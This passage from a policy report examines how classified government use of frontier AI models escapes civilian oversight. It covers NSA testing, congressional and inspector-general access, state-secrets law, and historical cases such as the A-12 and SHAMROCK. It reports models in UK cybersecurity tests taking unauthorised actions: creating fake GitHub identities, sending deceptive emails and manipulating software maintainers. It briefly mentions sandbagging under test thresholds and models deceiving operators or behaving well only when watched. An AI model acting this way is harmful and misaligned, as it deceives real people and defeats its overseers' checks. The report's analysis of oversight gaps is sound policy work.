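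Under these rules, one part of government could know a developer well while no civilian overseer knew about the developer's work. For example, a new company with less than $500 million in annual revenue could train a frontier model in Virginia solely for the NSA, under a contract that classifies the model's existence. The NSA would test the model, and NSA staff would work with the company every day.

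The company is too small to owe California summaries of internal risk, and its contract overrides the state's requirement that it publish a report. Federal secrecy law would probably override any similar requirement in New York or Illinois. The EU's rules would not apply, because the model never reaches the EU market, and CAISI would learn of the model only if the company or the NSA told it. The largest developers could not escape oversight so completely, because they have more duties and civilian overseers already know about them.

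### When the evaluator is also a customer

The NSA assesses AI models and also wants to use them. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). Access could mean using a company's service, running a copy on a government network or receiving a model for security tests. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

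The agency has evaluated whether Anthropic's Mythos can find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Defense One.

These roles give the agency conflicting incentives. A model that finds unknown software flaws is most useful to an attacker until the flaws are repaired, and a public warning about the model might prompt targets to look for them. In his June memorandum on national-security AI, Trump also told agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay, which could discourage an evaluator from reporting a fault that would hold one up. The NSA may also assess models from Anthropic, which has been in court with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies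 in conflict with the administration.

But the NSA, as a customer, also has good reasons to test carefully. It would be among the first to suffer if a model leaked secrets or attacked the wrong network. Few civilian bodies have comparable expertise in hacking, and only people with clearances can test a model against classified systems. The NSA has a formal role in defence as well as attack, because it and CISA helped the Treasury set up the executive order's clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws.

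These are strong arguments for involving the NSA, but weaker ones for leaving the final decision to its director. The order does not require the agency to separate the staff who test models from those who use them, or to have another body check its results. Budd's proposal that the NSA and CAISI work together would provide some check if CAISI's staff could see the classified results and report a disagreement.

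The same overlap exists at higher levels of government. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It also includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who pressed developers to supply models without their usual restrictions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that these appointments frame model safety as a matter for executive secrecy and overshadow the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

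### The case for secret tests

A detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers. Its tasks might contain working attacks or unpatched flaws, and its results could show a foreign intelligence service which model was most worth stealing. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could train a model to score just below a published threshold. Developers that knew the tasks could also train on them, so that the score no longer reflected what the model could do outside the test.

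These are good reasons to keep the tasks and some of the results secret. They apply less to the threshold, which officials could describe in general terms, such as whether a model can attack a well-defended network without human help. They hardly apply to the framework, which according to Constantin is not classified. Some people in Washington defend the administration's approach as flexible enough for a fast-moving technology, according to KQ2. Officials could keep that flexibility by revising the rules often, and still publish each revision.

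An agency does not need to classify a test to prevent developers from training models on it. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a testbed that evaluates models on "sequestered data", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Sequestered data is test material withheld from developers. The evaluator can then publish its methods and scores while keeping the questions private.

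### What the British institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests frontier models, has about eight times CAISSI's budget. In August 2026 it disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software projects.

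Nolan reported that the institute also described its own part in the incidents. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and its researchers still did not fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets. Other evaluators could use this information to check their own tests, and it would give an attacker little help. In the United States, an equivalent finding from the NSA's classified process might never reach another evaluator.

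These findings show that a government can publish serious results about a model's cyber behaviour without publishing the test itself. But the institute decides what to publish, and the findings concerned commercial models, so it might be less open about a model used by British intelligence. American analysts already rely on the institute's work. Harris and Cho, writing about considerations for Congress, cite its 2025 report on trends in frontier AI.

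### Does the White House accord reach classified work?

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment
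- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

None of these commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), mentions classified work. On a literal reading, a company's promise to monitor "its models" includes the versions it makes for the government. But auditors and board members would still have to hold clearances and have a need to know, and the accord cannot provide either. Some companies also could not keep the promise to monitor their models. Anthropic, for example, cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov after delivery.

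As in Illinois, an auditor without a clearance could still examine a company's unclassified work on a government variant. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to send the report to a regulator. The Associated Press noted that developers can limit outside evaluators' access or skip their evaluations, and that the administration has not said how it will monitor the accord.

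The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In July a bipartisan group of six House members had already proposed mandatory security audits of the most powerful models, conducted by auditors the Commerce Department accredits (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026)). The federal government could also give those auditors security clearances, which no state can do.

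## Who is cleared to check classified AI work?

Congress, inspectors general, federal auditors, a privacy board and the courts can see some classified information. They mostly oversee government agencies, so they usually deal with a frontier developer only as an agency's contractor. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed many of the inspectors general and most of the privacy board's members, and lawsuits have so far failed to reinstate them.

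### Congress

Members of Congress need no security clearance because their office gives them access to classified information. House members must swear not to disclose it, but senators take no such oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

Congressional staff need security clearances, and both chambers allow each member only a few cleared personal staff. A House member may have two, neither of whom may see "sensitive compartmented information", which includes much of what intelligence agencies learn from secret sources. A senator may also have two, or three if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services. Committees have no such cap, because their chairs decide which positions need a clearance. Most of Congress's capacity to examine a classified AI programme is therefore in the committees that oversee defence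 and intelligence.

By law, the executive must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The Armed Services and Appropriations committees oversee military programmes. The National Security Agency (NSA) answers to both groups, because it is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department.

Other members of Congress may learn much less. The House intelligence committee can refuse them access to its files, give them only a briefing, or stop them from taking notes or bringing staff. The executive branch can also ask the committee to limit access. By contrast, the House Armed Services Committee's rules let any House member see its classified material on request. A legislator drafting a civilian AI law might therefore get information about a military model but not about an intelligence agency's version of it.

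The executive may notify only the "Gang of Eight", rather than the full intelligence committees, about the most sensitive covert actions. The eight are the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. By custom, the executive may tell only the four committee leaders about other sensitive intelligence activities.

### Reporting on special access programmes

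Section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* governs what the Pentagon must tell Congress about its special access programmes. The Pentagon may not start one until 30 days after it notifies the defence committees. It must also submit two annual reports. One describes each programme and gives its milestones and costs, and the other justifies each new programme and identifies existing ones with similar technology or missions.

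Both annual reports have lapsed. A 2016 law, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* (2020), listed them among the Pentagon reports that would end after 31 December 2021. A copy of section 119 issued in August 2025 still includes a note about this. Section 119 no longer guarantees the committees a yearly update, but they should still hear about a programme before it begins because the 30-day rule was not on the list.

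The committees can also follow a programme through its budget, which they control. Another provision, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, bars the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence from ending the defence committees' access to any classified programme that was open to them when the defence authorisation act for 2022 became law.

Fewer legislators must be told about waived programmes. The defence secretary may leave information out of the reports if including it would harm national security, but must decide this case by case. The secretary must then give the information and the reasons for the waiver to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. These are usually counted as eight people, but the section's definition of the defence committees also includes the two defence appropriations subcommittees, whose leaders could bring the number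 to twelve.

As worded, this waiver does not cover the 30-day rule, so the full committees should still learn that a waived programme is about to start. Practice seems to differ. Under Air Force guidance quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, members of the defence committees have access to all special access programmes except waived ones.

The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* sets a stricter schedule for intelligence agencies' controlled access programmes. The director of national intelligence must brief Congress on each one at least twice a year, and whenever a relevant committee or congressional leader asks. The briefings go to the intelligence and appropriations committees and the leaders of both chambers, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3091a*.

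Congress designed these rules to track programmes and money. Section 119 does not require the Pentagon to identify the AI models in a programme, how much computing power went into training them, or what tests of them found. A committee could know the cost of a cyber programme without knowing that the programme depended on a frontier model. If the programme adopted a better model a year later, the 30-day rule would not clearly require a new notice. An ordinary copy of a commercial model on a classified network might not belong to a special access programme.

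### Inspectors general

The Defense Department, the NSA, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence each have an inspector general, who investigates waste, abuse and illegality from inside the agency. Inspectors general have cleared staff and a legal right to the agency's records, so they are probably the overseers best placed to find out whether anyone tested a classified model before using it.

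This access has limits. The defence secretary may stop an investigation that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans if necessary to protect national security, but Congress must then receive an explanation. The heads of several intelligence agencies have similar powers.

On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, Robert Storch. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing an inspector general, and Trump gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

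The offices kept their staff and legal powers. But Reyes' ruling shows that the notice rule gives an individual inspector little protection, since a president who follows it can still remove one after 30 days. An inspector general who found that an agency had hidden a dangerous fault in a model would have to weigh the risk of being removed. The Senate offers some protection because it must confirm the permanent heads of the main defence and intelligence watchdogs.

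### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It belongs to the legislative branch, and its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term. Only Congress can remove the comptroller general, so the GAO is better protected from a president than an inspector general is.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has cleared auditors who regularly examine secret weapons programmes, but its access to intelligence is more limited. Agencies can refuse it some records about foreign intelligence, and it cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The director of national intelligence has directed agencies to cooperate with GAO audits in general, but allows them to withhold information about sources, methods and covert action.

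The GAO would probably find it easier to audit how the Pentagon buys and tests AI for logistics or mission planning than how the NSA uses a model to break into foreign networks. Gene Dodaro's term as comptroller general ended in December 2025, and his deputy, Orice Williams Brown, took over as acting head. The office can continue its audits, but an acting head may be more reluctant to start a long dispute over access.

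### The privacy board

The five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy and civil liberties. It can see classified information, and its reviews of surveillance programmes are among the most detailed public sources on them. Its remit would cover a model that searched intercepted messages for terrorists, but probably not one that attacked Chinese computer networks.

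In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left one Republican and no quorum, as Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025) explains. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten sued. The third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

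Judge Reggie Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten in May 2025. He wrote that the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" if the president could dismiss members freely (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). On 1 July the D.C. Circuit suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*, the court reasoned that Congress must explicitly restrict the president's removal power and that the board's statute does not.

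The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The Supreme Court's final ruling, in the summer of 2026, expanded the president's power to remove executive officials, with few exceptions. Days later, the White House cited the ruling to justify dismissing members of the Election Assistance Commission (Scripps News, *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*).

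The privacy board's case came before the D.C. Circuit again in November 2026. The members' lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board by moving the board out of the president's executive office and deleting a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The argument is plausible, but to accept it the court would have to infer a protection against firing that the statute does not state, and *Slaughter* has made even stated protections harder to rely on.

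A victory for Felten and LeBlanc might also have little practical effect. Felten could serve until January 2026 at the latest, while LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, according to Walton's order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). LeBlanc could return, but the board needs three members for a quorum.

The board's staff have continued to work, and in spring 2026 they published a report on Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies. They found that the FBI's searches for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). Staff can therefore still obtain and publish facts about a secret programme. But they have less standing than a full board to challenge an agency that refuses to cooperate. The report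 also largely favoured the programme, so it does not show how the White House would react to serious criticism.

### The courts and the state-secrets privilege

Federal judges do not need clearances, but they see classified information only when someone brings a case. A person harmed by a classified model would first have to find out that an agency had used it, then show a concrete injury. The government could still invoke the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure could endanger national security.

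The modern rules for the state secrets privilege come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about a military plane crash. The head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge, sometimes without looking at the evidence, then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence is unavailable however badly the other side needs it, and some cases cannot continue without it.

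The privilege can also end lawsuits against private companies. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly arranged flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners. The government intervened, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case by six votes to five. A court might likewise dismiss a lawsuit against a developer over a model's role in an intelligence operation.

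Secrecy can also hurt developers in court. *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) arose after the Navy cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft and the manufacturers blamed the government for withholding what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court held that the dispute could not be resolved without exposing secrets, so neither side could recover money from the other on those claims. A developer that blamed an agency for misusing a classified model might be unable to recover money for the same reason.

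Lawsuits can still reveal a good deal when the relevant facts are unclassified, as Anthropic's did about Claude Gov. But Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to sue, which a developer satisfied with its classified contracts would lack.

### What a cleared employee may report

If an AI developer's engineer working at an intelligence agency discovers that a model is deceiving its operators, the engineer can tell cleared managers who need to know or go to the agency's inspector general. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, contractors' employees may also take an "urgent concern" to Congress. Urgent concerns include serious problems, violations of law and deficiencies in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, but not differences of opinion about public policy.

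The process usually begins with the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An employee who wants to approach the committees directly must first notify the agency through the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions on handling classified information. The agency therefore generally learns of the complaint before Congress does.

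The engineer's legal protection depends on the customer. Federal law bars a defence contractor from punishing an employee for reporting a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, to Congress, an inspector general or the GAO, among others, but it excludes most disclosures about work for intelligence agencies. Separate rules protect employees of intelligence contractors, but those rules depend on the executive branch to enforce them. An employee who loses a clearance may also lose the job, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* courts have generally refused to review the merits of clearance decisions.

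California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That might not include an engineer who helps an agency use a model. The act's exclusion for lawful federal activity may also apply. The most serious limit is that California cannot authorise the engineer to give classified facts to its attorney general.

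The state law might still help a safety researcher who took a classified concern to an inspector general. It also protects reports to a "federal authority", so the researcher could argue that California law forbids the employer from retaliating. But to prove the case in court, the researcher might need evidence that the federal government refused to release.

### Deeks' "double black box"

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House national-security lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes it harder to hold secret government to account. One black box is the classified world, which outsiders cannot see into, and the other is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may not understand.

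The secrecy of classified work and the opacity of AI models make each other worse. A cleared overseer of an ordinary secret programme can question the officials who made a decision and read their reasons, but officials who relied on a model may be unable to explain why it identified one person as a threat and not another. Outside researchers can test an opaque civilian model and publish what they find, which classification prevents them from doing with a secret one. Deeks is concerned that agencies will find it harder to show that they act lawfully and competently, give proper reasons and take responsibility for mistakes.

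Deeks's main remedy is a statute for high-risk uses of AI in national security, modelled partly on the rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation and Congress to receive notice. She also wants closer scrutiny within the executive branch, with lawyers and technical experts involved early. Because formal oversight is weak, she looks to other checks, including technology companies and foreign allies.

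AI is not necessarily harder to examine than people. An official's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and an investigator can run the same model thousands of times with slightly different inputs, which is impossible with a human analyst. But this helps only if the overseer has the model, the records of its use and the skill to test it, and secrecy restricts all three.

Defence officials might object that presidential approval would slow the adoption of AI while China moved ahead. A narrow definition of high-risk uses would reduce the delay, but it would give agencies an incentive to label their systems low-risk. A weakness of the covert-action model is that the executive can limit notice to eight people, who may have little technical help.

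The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes it harder to rely on companies to check their government customers, because other developers may conclude that doing so is too expensive. This strengthens Deeks' case for a statute, which would not depend on a company's willingness to risk its contracts.

### Who could examine a model or question its developer?

To test a classified model, an overseer needs access to the model, secure computers to run it on, and cleared staff who know how to evaluate it. None of the US oversight bodies is known to have all three. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. The GAO is now the best equipped of these bodies for technical work, because it has a science and technology team and published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. But it usually works by examining an agency's records and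 interviewing staff.

Congress could borrow experts, but they would have to hold clearances and have a need to know. Congress's secure facilities are mainly for reading documents and attending briefings. The House requires its offices to keep Top Secret and special access material in certified secure rooms, but running a frontier model would require more than such a room.

These bodies can be useful even without technical staff. An inspector general can discover that nobody tested a model, or that a commander ignored a bad result, without running the model. But the inspector would need help from professional model evaluators to judge whether the tests were any good, or whether a model had learned to behave well only when watched.

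The bodies' powers over developers vary more than their technical skills do.

| Body | How it can get information from a developer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Subpoenas for documents and testimony | The executive may try to block the release of classified information |
| Inspectors general | Subpoenas for documents; the Defense Department's can also compel testimony | The inquiry must concern the agency's work |
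| GAO | Inspection of records under many large federal contracts | The records must relate to the contract |
| Privacy board | A request that the attorney general issue a subpoena | A majority of the board must approve the request |
| Courts | Orders to produce evidence in a lawsuit | Someone must sue, and the government may claim the state-secrets privilege |

Congress has the widest reach. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes its lessons as generally applicable to private companies as well as agencies. A committee could ask a developer about all its unreleased models, whether or not an agency had bought them. Most of the other bodies could not examine a model that the developer had not yet supplied to the government.

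A dispute from the 1970s shows what might happen if the executive objected to a demand from Congress. A House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for government letters asking the company to help with wiretaps. AT&T was prepared to hand them over, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. In two rulings, in 1976 and 1977, the D.C. Circuit avoided deciding in favor of either branch and pushed them to negotiate. A developer with classified contracts could likewise receive a lawful demand from Congress and an order from the executive not to comply. By the time the two branches settled the matter, the agency using the developer's model might have replaced it with a newer one.

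Oversight also requires the power to act on information. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model, but an inspector general or the GAO can only recommend that an agency stop using one. Congress can cut funding or change the law, but a single committee cannot order a model's withdrawal.

### Britain and the Netherlands

In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament and oversees MI5, MI6 and the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. The prime minister nominates the members, and ministers can withhold sensitive information from them. In 2025 the committee complained that it depended for its staff and resources on the Cabinet Office, which is part of the government it oversees.

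Britain also has an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who inspects the agencies' use of surveillance powers. Other judges in the same office must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect, except in urgent cases. A Technology Advisory Panel helps the commissioner and these judges understand new methods. Telecoms companies that assist with warrants must give the commissioner the information he needs, so a cleared overseer can question a private supplier directly. But these powers concern surveillance and would not give the commissioner a general power to inspect an AI developer's models.

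The Netherlands divides the work between two bodies. The TIB reviews ministers' approval of certain intrusive powers before the intelligence services may use them, and its decisions are binding. At least two of its three members must have experience as judges, and the third has brought technical expertise. The CTIVD reviews what the services have done. It has direct access to their systems, so it does not have to rely on them to choose which records to hand over.

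A temporary Dutch law that took effect in 2024 moved some checks on cyber operations from the TIB to the CTIVD, which can monitor an operation as it happens and order the services to stop it. Ongoing monitoring could suit AI, because a model's behaviour may change as it receives new data or tools after approval. But the CTIVD supervises the two intelligence services, not the companies that supply them, and it would need the developer's help to find out how a model was trained.

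## What have earlier secret programmes kept from their overseers?

Secret programmes in the United States have hidden pollution, overspending and surveillance from their overseers. Official inquiries and court rulings document five cases, which differ in who gained from the concealment. One case covers two surveillance programmes, which are listed separately here.

| Case | Who gained most | How long it lasted | What ended it |
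|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky Flats weapons plant | The contractor | Start unclear; until 1989 | An FBI raid |
| A-12 aircraft | The Navy's programme office | About 11 months | The contractors' admission |
| National Reconnaissance Office headquarters | The agency | Up to 21 months | A Senate committee's audit |
| SHAMROCK (telegrams) | The agency | 30 years | A Senate investigation |
| Post-2001 surveillance | The White House | Four years | A newspaper report |
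| Groom Lake waste | The executive branch | Inspection results secret since 1995 | A lawsuit led to inspections, but not to publication |

### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made triggers for nuclear weapons. Rockwell International ran it from 1975 for the Department of Energy (DOE), which was both Rockwell's customer and its supervisor. FBI agents raided the plant in 1989. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours under hazardous-waste laws and the Clean Water Act, and a judge later approved its $18.5 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell's $18.5-Million Fine Stands* (1992). Investigators had also looked into alleged discharges into two streams that supplied water to four Colorado cities.

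The plea established only that Rockwell broke environmental law. The accusation that it also deceived its overseers comes from the grand jury, a panel of citizens who heard the prosecutors' evidence in private. According to an unofficial full copy of their report (Special Grand Jury 89-2, 1992), the jurors accused Rockwell of controlling the DOE "through the flow of information" about environmental conditions at the plant. They also faulted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Colorado's health department for poor oversight. Because Rockwell pleaded guilty, no trial tested these claims.

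According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), Rockwell blamed its customer, the DOE, telling the court that the department had restricted funds for environmental protection and had advised it that the plant was exempt from crucial environmental laws. If that is true, Rockwell took the word of a department that needed the plant to keep producing weapons, and relied on an exemption that did not exist.

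The grand jurors wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three from the DOE, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), but prosecutors settled with the company. A House subcommittee accused the Justice Department of "extreme conservatism and lack of aggressiveness" (Los Angeles Times, *Justice Dept. Blasted for Curbs on Nuclear Plant Report*, 1993). The department replied that the case had not gone perfectly but that no improper influence had affected it.

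It is hard to tell how much national-security secrecy contributed to the oversight failures at Rocky Flats, because civilian regulators also had duties there and, according to the jurors, performed them badly. The clearer problem is that the DOE depended on the contractor for information about the contractor's own conduct.

### The A-12 aircraft

The A-12 was a stealth bomber designed to fly from aircraft carriers, and the Navy ran it as a special access programme from the start. In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won a development contract with a ceiling price of $4.777 billion and had to pay any costs above it. The first flight was due in June 1990.

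A Pentagon office routinely examined contractors' cost data and gave senior managers its own forecasts. According to Abba (2026), a former analyst there, it could not do this for the Navy's A-12 because the programme was highly classified. The Navy sent the relevant reports to the Pentagon every quarter, but officials stored them under special access rules. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the programme also did not produce a standard report for Navy headquarters because the software for preparing it ran on a computer in an uncleared building.

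Some people with access had noticed the problem early. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) describes a July 1989 footnote in which a Navy cost analyst pointed to a possible overrun of about $200 million. That October, the Pentagon comptroller's staff drafted a warning of a $500 million overrun and a one-year delay. They withdrew it after the Navy secretary and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, John Betti, disagreed with it.

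The cost office's head, Gaylord Christle, first gained access on 26 March 1990, during a review of four aircraft programmes. Within a day or two he estimated that the A-12 would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion. Betti heard the estimate on 4 April but trusted the Navy's and contractors' assurances instead, because he considered Christle a "new kid on the block". On 26 April Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the contractors could finish development within the ceiling.

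On 31 May the Navy ordered six production A-12 aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors admitted that they would exceed the price ceiling, miss the date for the first flight and fail to meet some specifications. The Pentagon had spent about $3 billion on the A-12 when it cancelled the contract in January 1991, according to the GAO. The cancellation led to *General Dynamics v. United States*, a Supreme Court case on state secrets.

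The programme office had the most to gain from optimistic figures, because it needed approval to continue. Abba writes that one admiral suppressed unfavourable cost data so as not to distract a senior Navy official from giving that approval. The inspector general found no intentional suppression within the defence secretary's office, where officials had heard Christle's estimate and discounted it. The contractors also benefited for a time. Auditors found that the government had overpaid them by about $227 million, largely because their bills were not based on acceptable cost estimates. The Navy later recovered the money.

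Security rules gave a contractor control over its overseers' notes. When Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics in January 1990, they had to hand in their notes for a security review. One set went missing, and the company concluded that the lost notes had contained nothing classified. The procedure appeared to follow the regulations, but the inspector general objected to any rule that let a contractor hold its overseers' work.

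The A-12 is good evidence that secrecy can delay discovery, since Christle found the overrun almost as soon as he saw the data. But access alone did not solve the problem. The Navy's own inquiry concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the difficulties if officials had used them properly, and Betti knew of Christle's estimate three weeks before Cheney spoke to Congress.

Congress had already tried to learn more about such programmes by requiring reports on them in a defence law for 1988 and 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service (1989). Even with these reports, Cheney gave Congress the wrong forecast.

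### The National Reconnaissance Office

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates American spy satellites. The government did not acknowledge the agency's existence until 1992, when the NRO was already building a headquarters of about a million square feet in Virginia. The cover story was that the site was an office complex for the company Rockwell.

In November 1992 the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) told Senate Intelligence Committee staff that its new headquarters would cost $186 million. A senator later said the committee received no further cost information until it raised concerns (Congressional Record, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995*, 1994). By August 1994 the price had reached $310 million. The committee's chairman, Dennis DeConcini, said members had known about the building but had received the figures piecemeal, buried in larger intelligence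 accounts (Los Angeles Times, *White House Kept in Dark on $310-Million Spy Office*). After the committee's audit, President Clinton declassified the project and ordered an inquiry into why Congress and the White House had not known the details.

Members of the House Intelligence Committee disputed that the NRO had hidden anything. Representative Larry Combest called charges of deception "absolutely erroneous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Defends Spy Satellite Agency* (1994). The 1992 figure had excluded furniture and communications equipment, among other things, which may explain part of the increase. Perhaps nobody lied, and the secret budget made a large sum easy to overlook. Congress adopted a remedy that would help in either case, requiring agencies to clearly identify any intelligence construction project costing more than $750,000 (Congressional Record (1994)).

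In 1995 newspapers reported that the NRO had also built up a large reserve of unspent money without its overseers' full knowledge. Estimates ranged from about $1 billion to nearly $4 billion, and the NRO's director and deputy director lost their jobs in February 1996. Such a reserve lets an agency pay for new projects or cover overruns without asking Congress for more money. But some of the NRO's managers had reportedly lost track of the money, so part of the problem may have been poor accounting across separate secret programmes.

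### Telegraph and telephone companies

In an operation called SHAMROCK, the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors obtained copies of many international telegrams from three American companies between August 1945 and May 1975, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. RCA Global and ITT World Communications handed over most of their international traffic, and the NSA selected the messages it wanted. Western Union International sorted its traffic itself and supplied copies of messages for certain foreign targets, along with everything sent to one country.

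The companies understood at the outset that the government would extract only the messages of foreign intelligence targets. The Church Committee (1975) reported that they also decided to keep no documents, and that the government's surviving papers covered only discussions in 1947 and 1949. From the early 1960s until 1973, the NSA also searched international communications for Americans on its watch lists.

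The operation was well hidden from outsiders. Congress had no permanent intelligence committees during those 30 years, and people who sent telegrams had no reason to suspect anything because their messages still arrived. The collection stopped in May 1975, while the Church Committee, a temporary Senate committee, was investigating the intelligence agencies. Its chairman, Frank Church, made the findings public that November.

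Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a special court to approve foreign intelligence surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect some communications without that court's approval. Private companies again cooperated. The law did not require the attorney general to certify the programme, but former attorney general Alberto Gonzales told investigators it was important for the companies' staff to know that the attorney general had approved it, according to a joint report by five Inspectors General (2009).

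The White House began briefing some members of Congress on this programme on 25 October 2001, and the NSA's inspector general, who was cleared, also learned of it. But in December 2003, the inspector general and an NSA lawyer asked to see the Justice Department's memo setting out the legal argument for the programme. The vice-president's counsel refused, saying that the request had to come from the NSA's director. The national-security blog emptywheel (2013) noted this refusal, citing the inspector general's own report.

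The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. The Justice Department released a partly declassified version of the full report by the inspectors general only after the newspaper sued for it, according to the department's inspector general (DOJ OIG). By then Congress had protected the companies from many lawsuits and from the state inquiries.

SHAMROCK mainly benefited the NSA, which gained a steady supply of messages. The later programme also benefited the White House, which could pursue a disputed legal theory without defending it in court. The NSA relied on private companies in both programmes. According to emptywheel's notes, Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, warned that losing them would irrevocably damage the agency's signals intelligence. An agency that depends this much on companies has a strong reason to shield them from scrutiny.

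### Groom Lake

Groom Lake, known as Area 51, is a secret Air Force site in Nevada. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, former workers and their families alleged that the government burned hazardous waste in open trenches there in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and that this caused breathing problems, cancers and skin rashes.

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal law on hazardous waste, requires military sites to list their waste and the EPA to inspect them, and the public must be able to read the results. The president may exempt a site if this is in the "paramount interest" of the United States, but each exemption lasts only a year and must be reported to Congress. Workers sued the Air Force for allegedly breaking this law and the EPA for failing to enforce it.

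#### The inspection

The workers' lawsuit against the EPA achieved part of its aim. EPA staff inspected the site between December 1994 and March 1995, after they sued. The Air Force gave the EPA an inventory of its waste, and the two agencies signed an agreement on future compliance. Nevada officials with the right clearances received the inspection report. The trial judge found that the lawsuit had brought about these inspections, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998).

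A civilian regulator could therefore inspect one of the country's most secret sites, and state officials could read what it found. Both required the federal government's cooperation, but the inspectors had a legal advantage because RCRA covered the site unless the president exempted it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, excludes military systems automatically.

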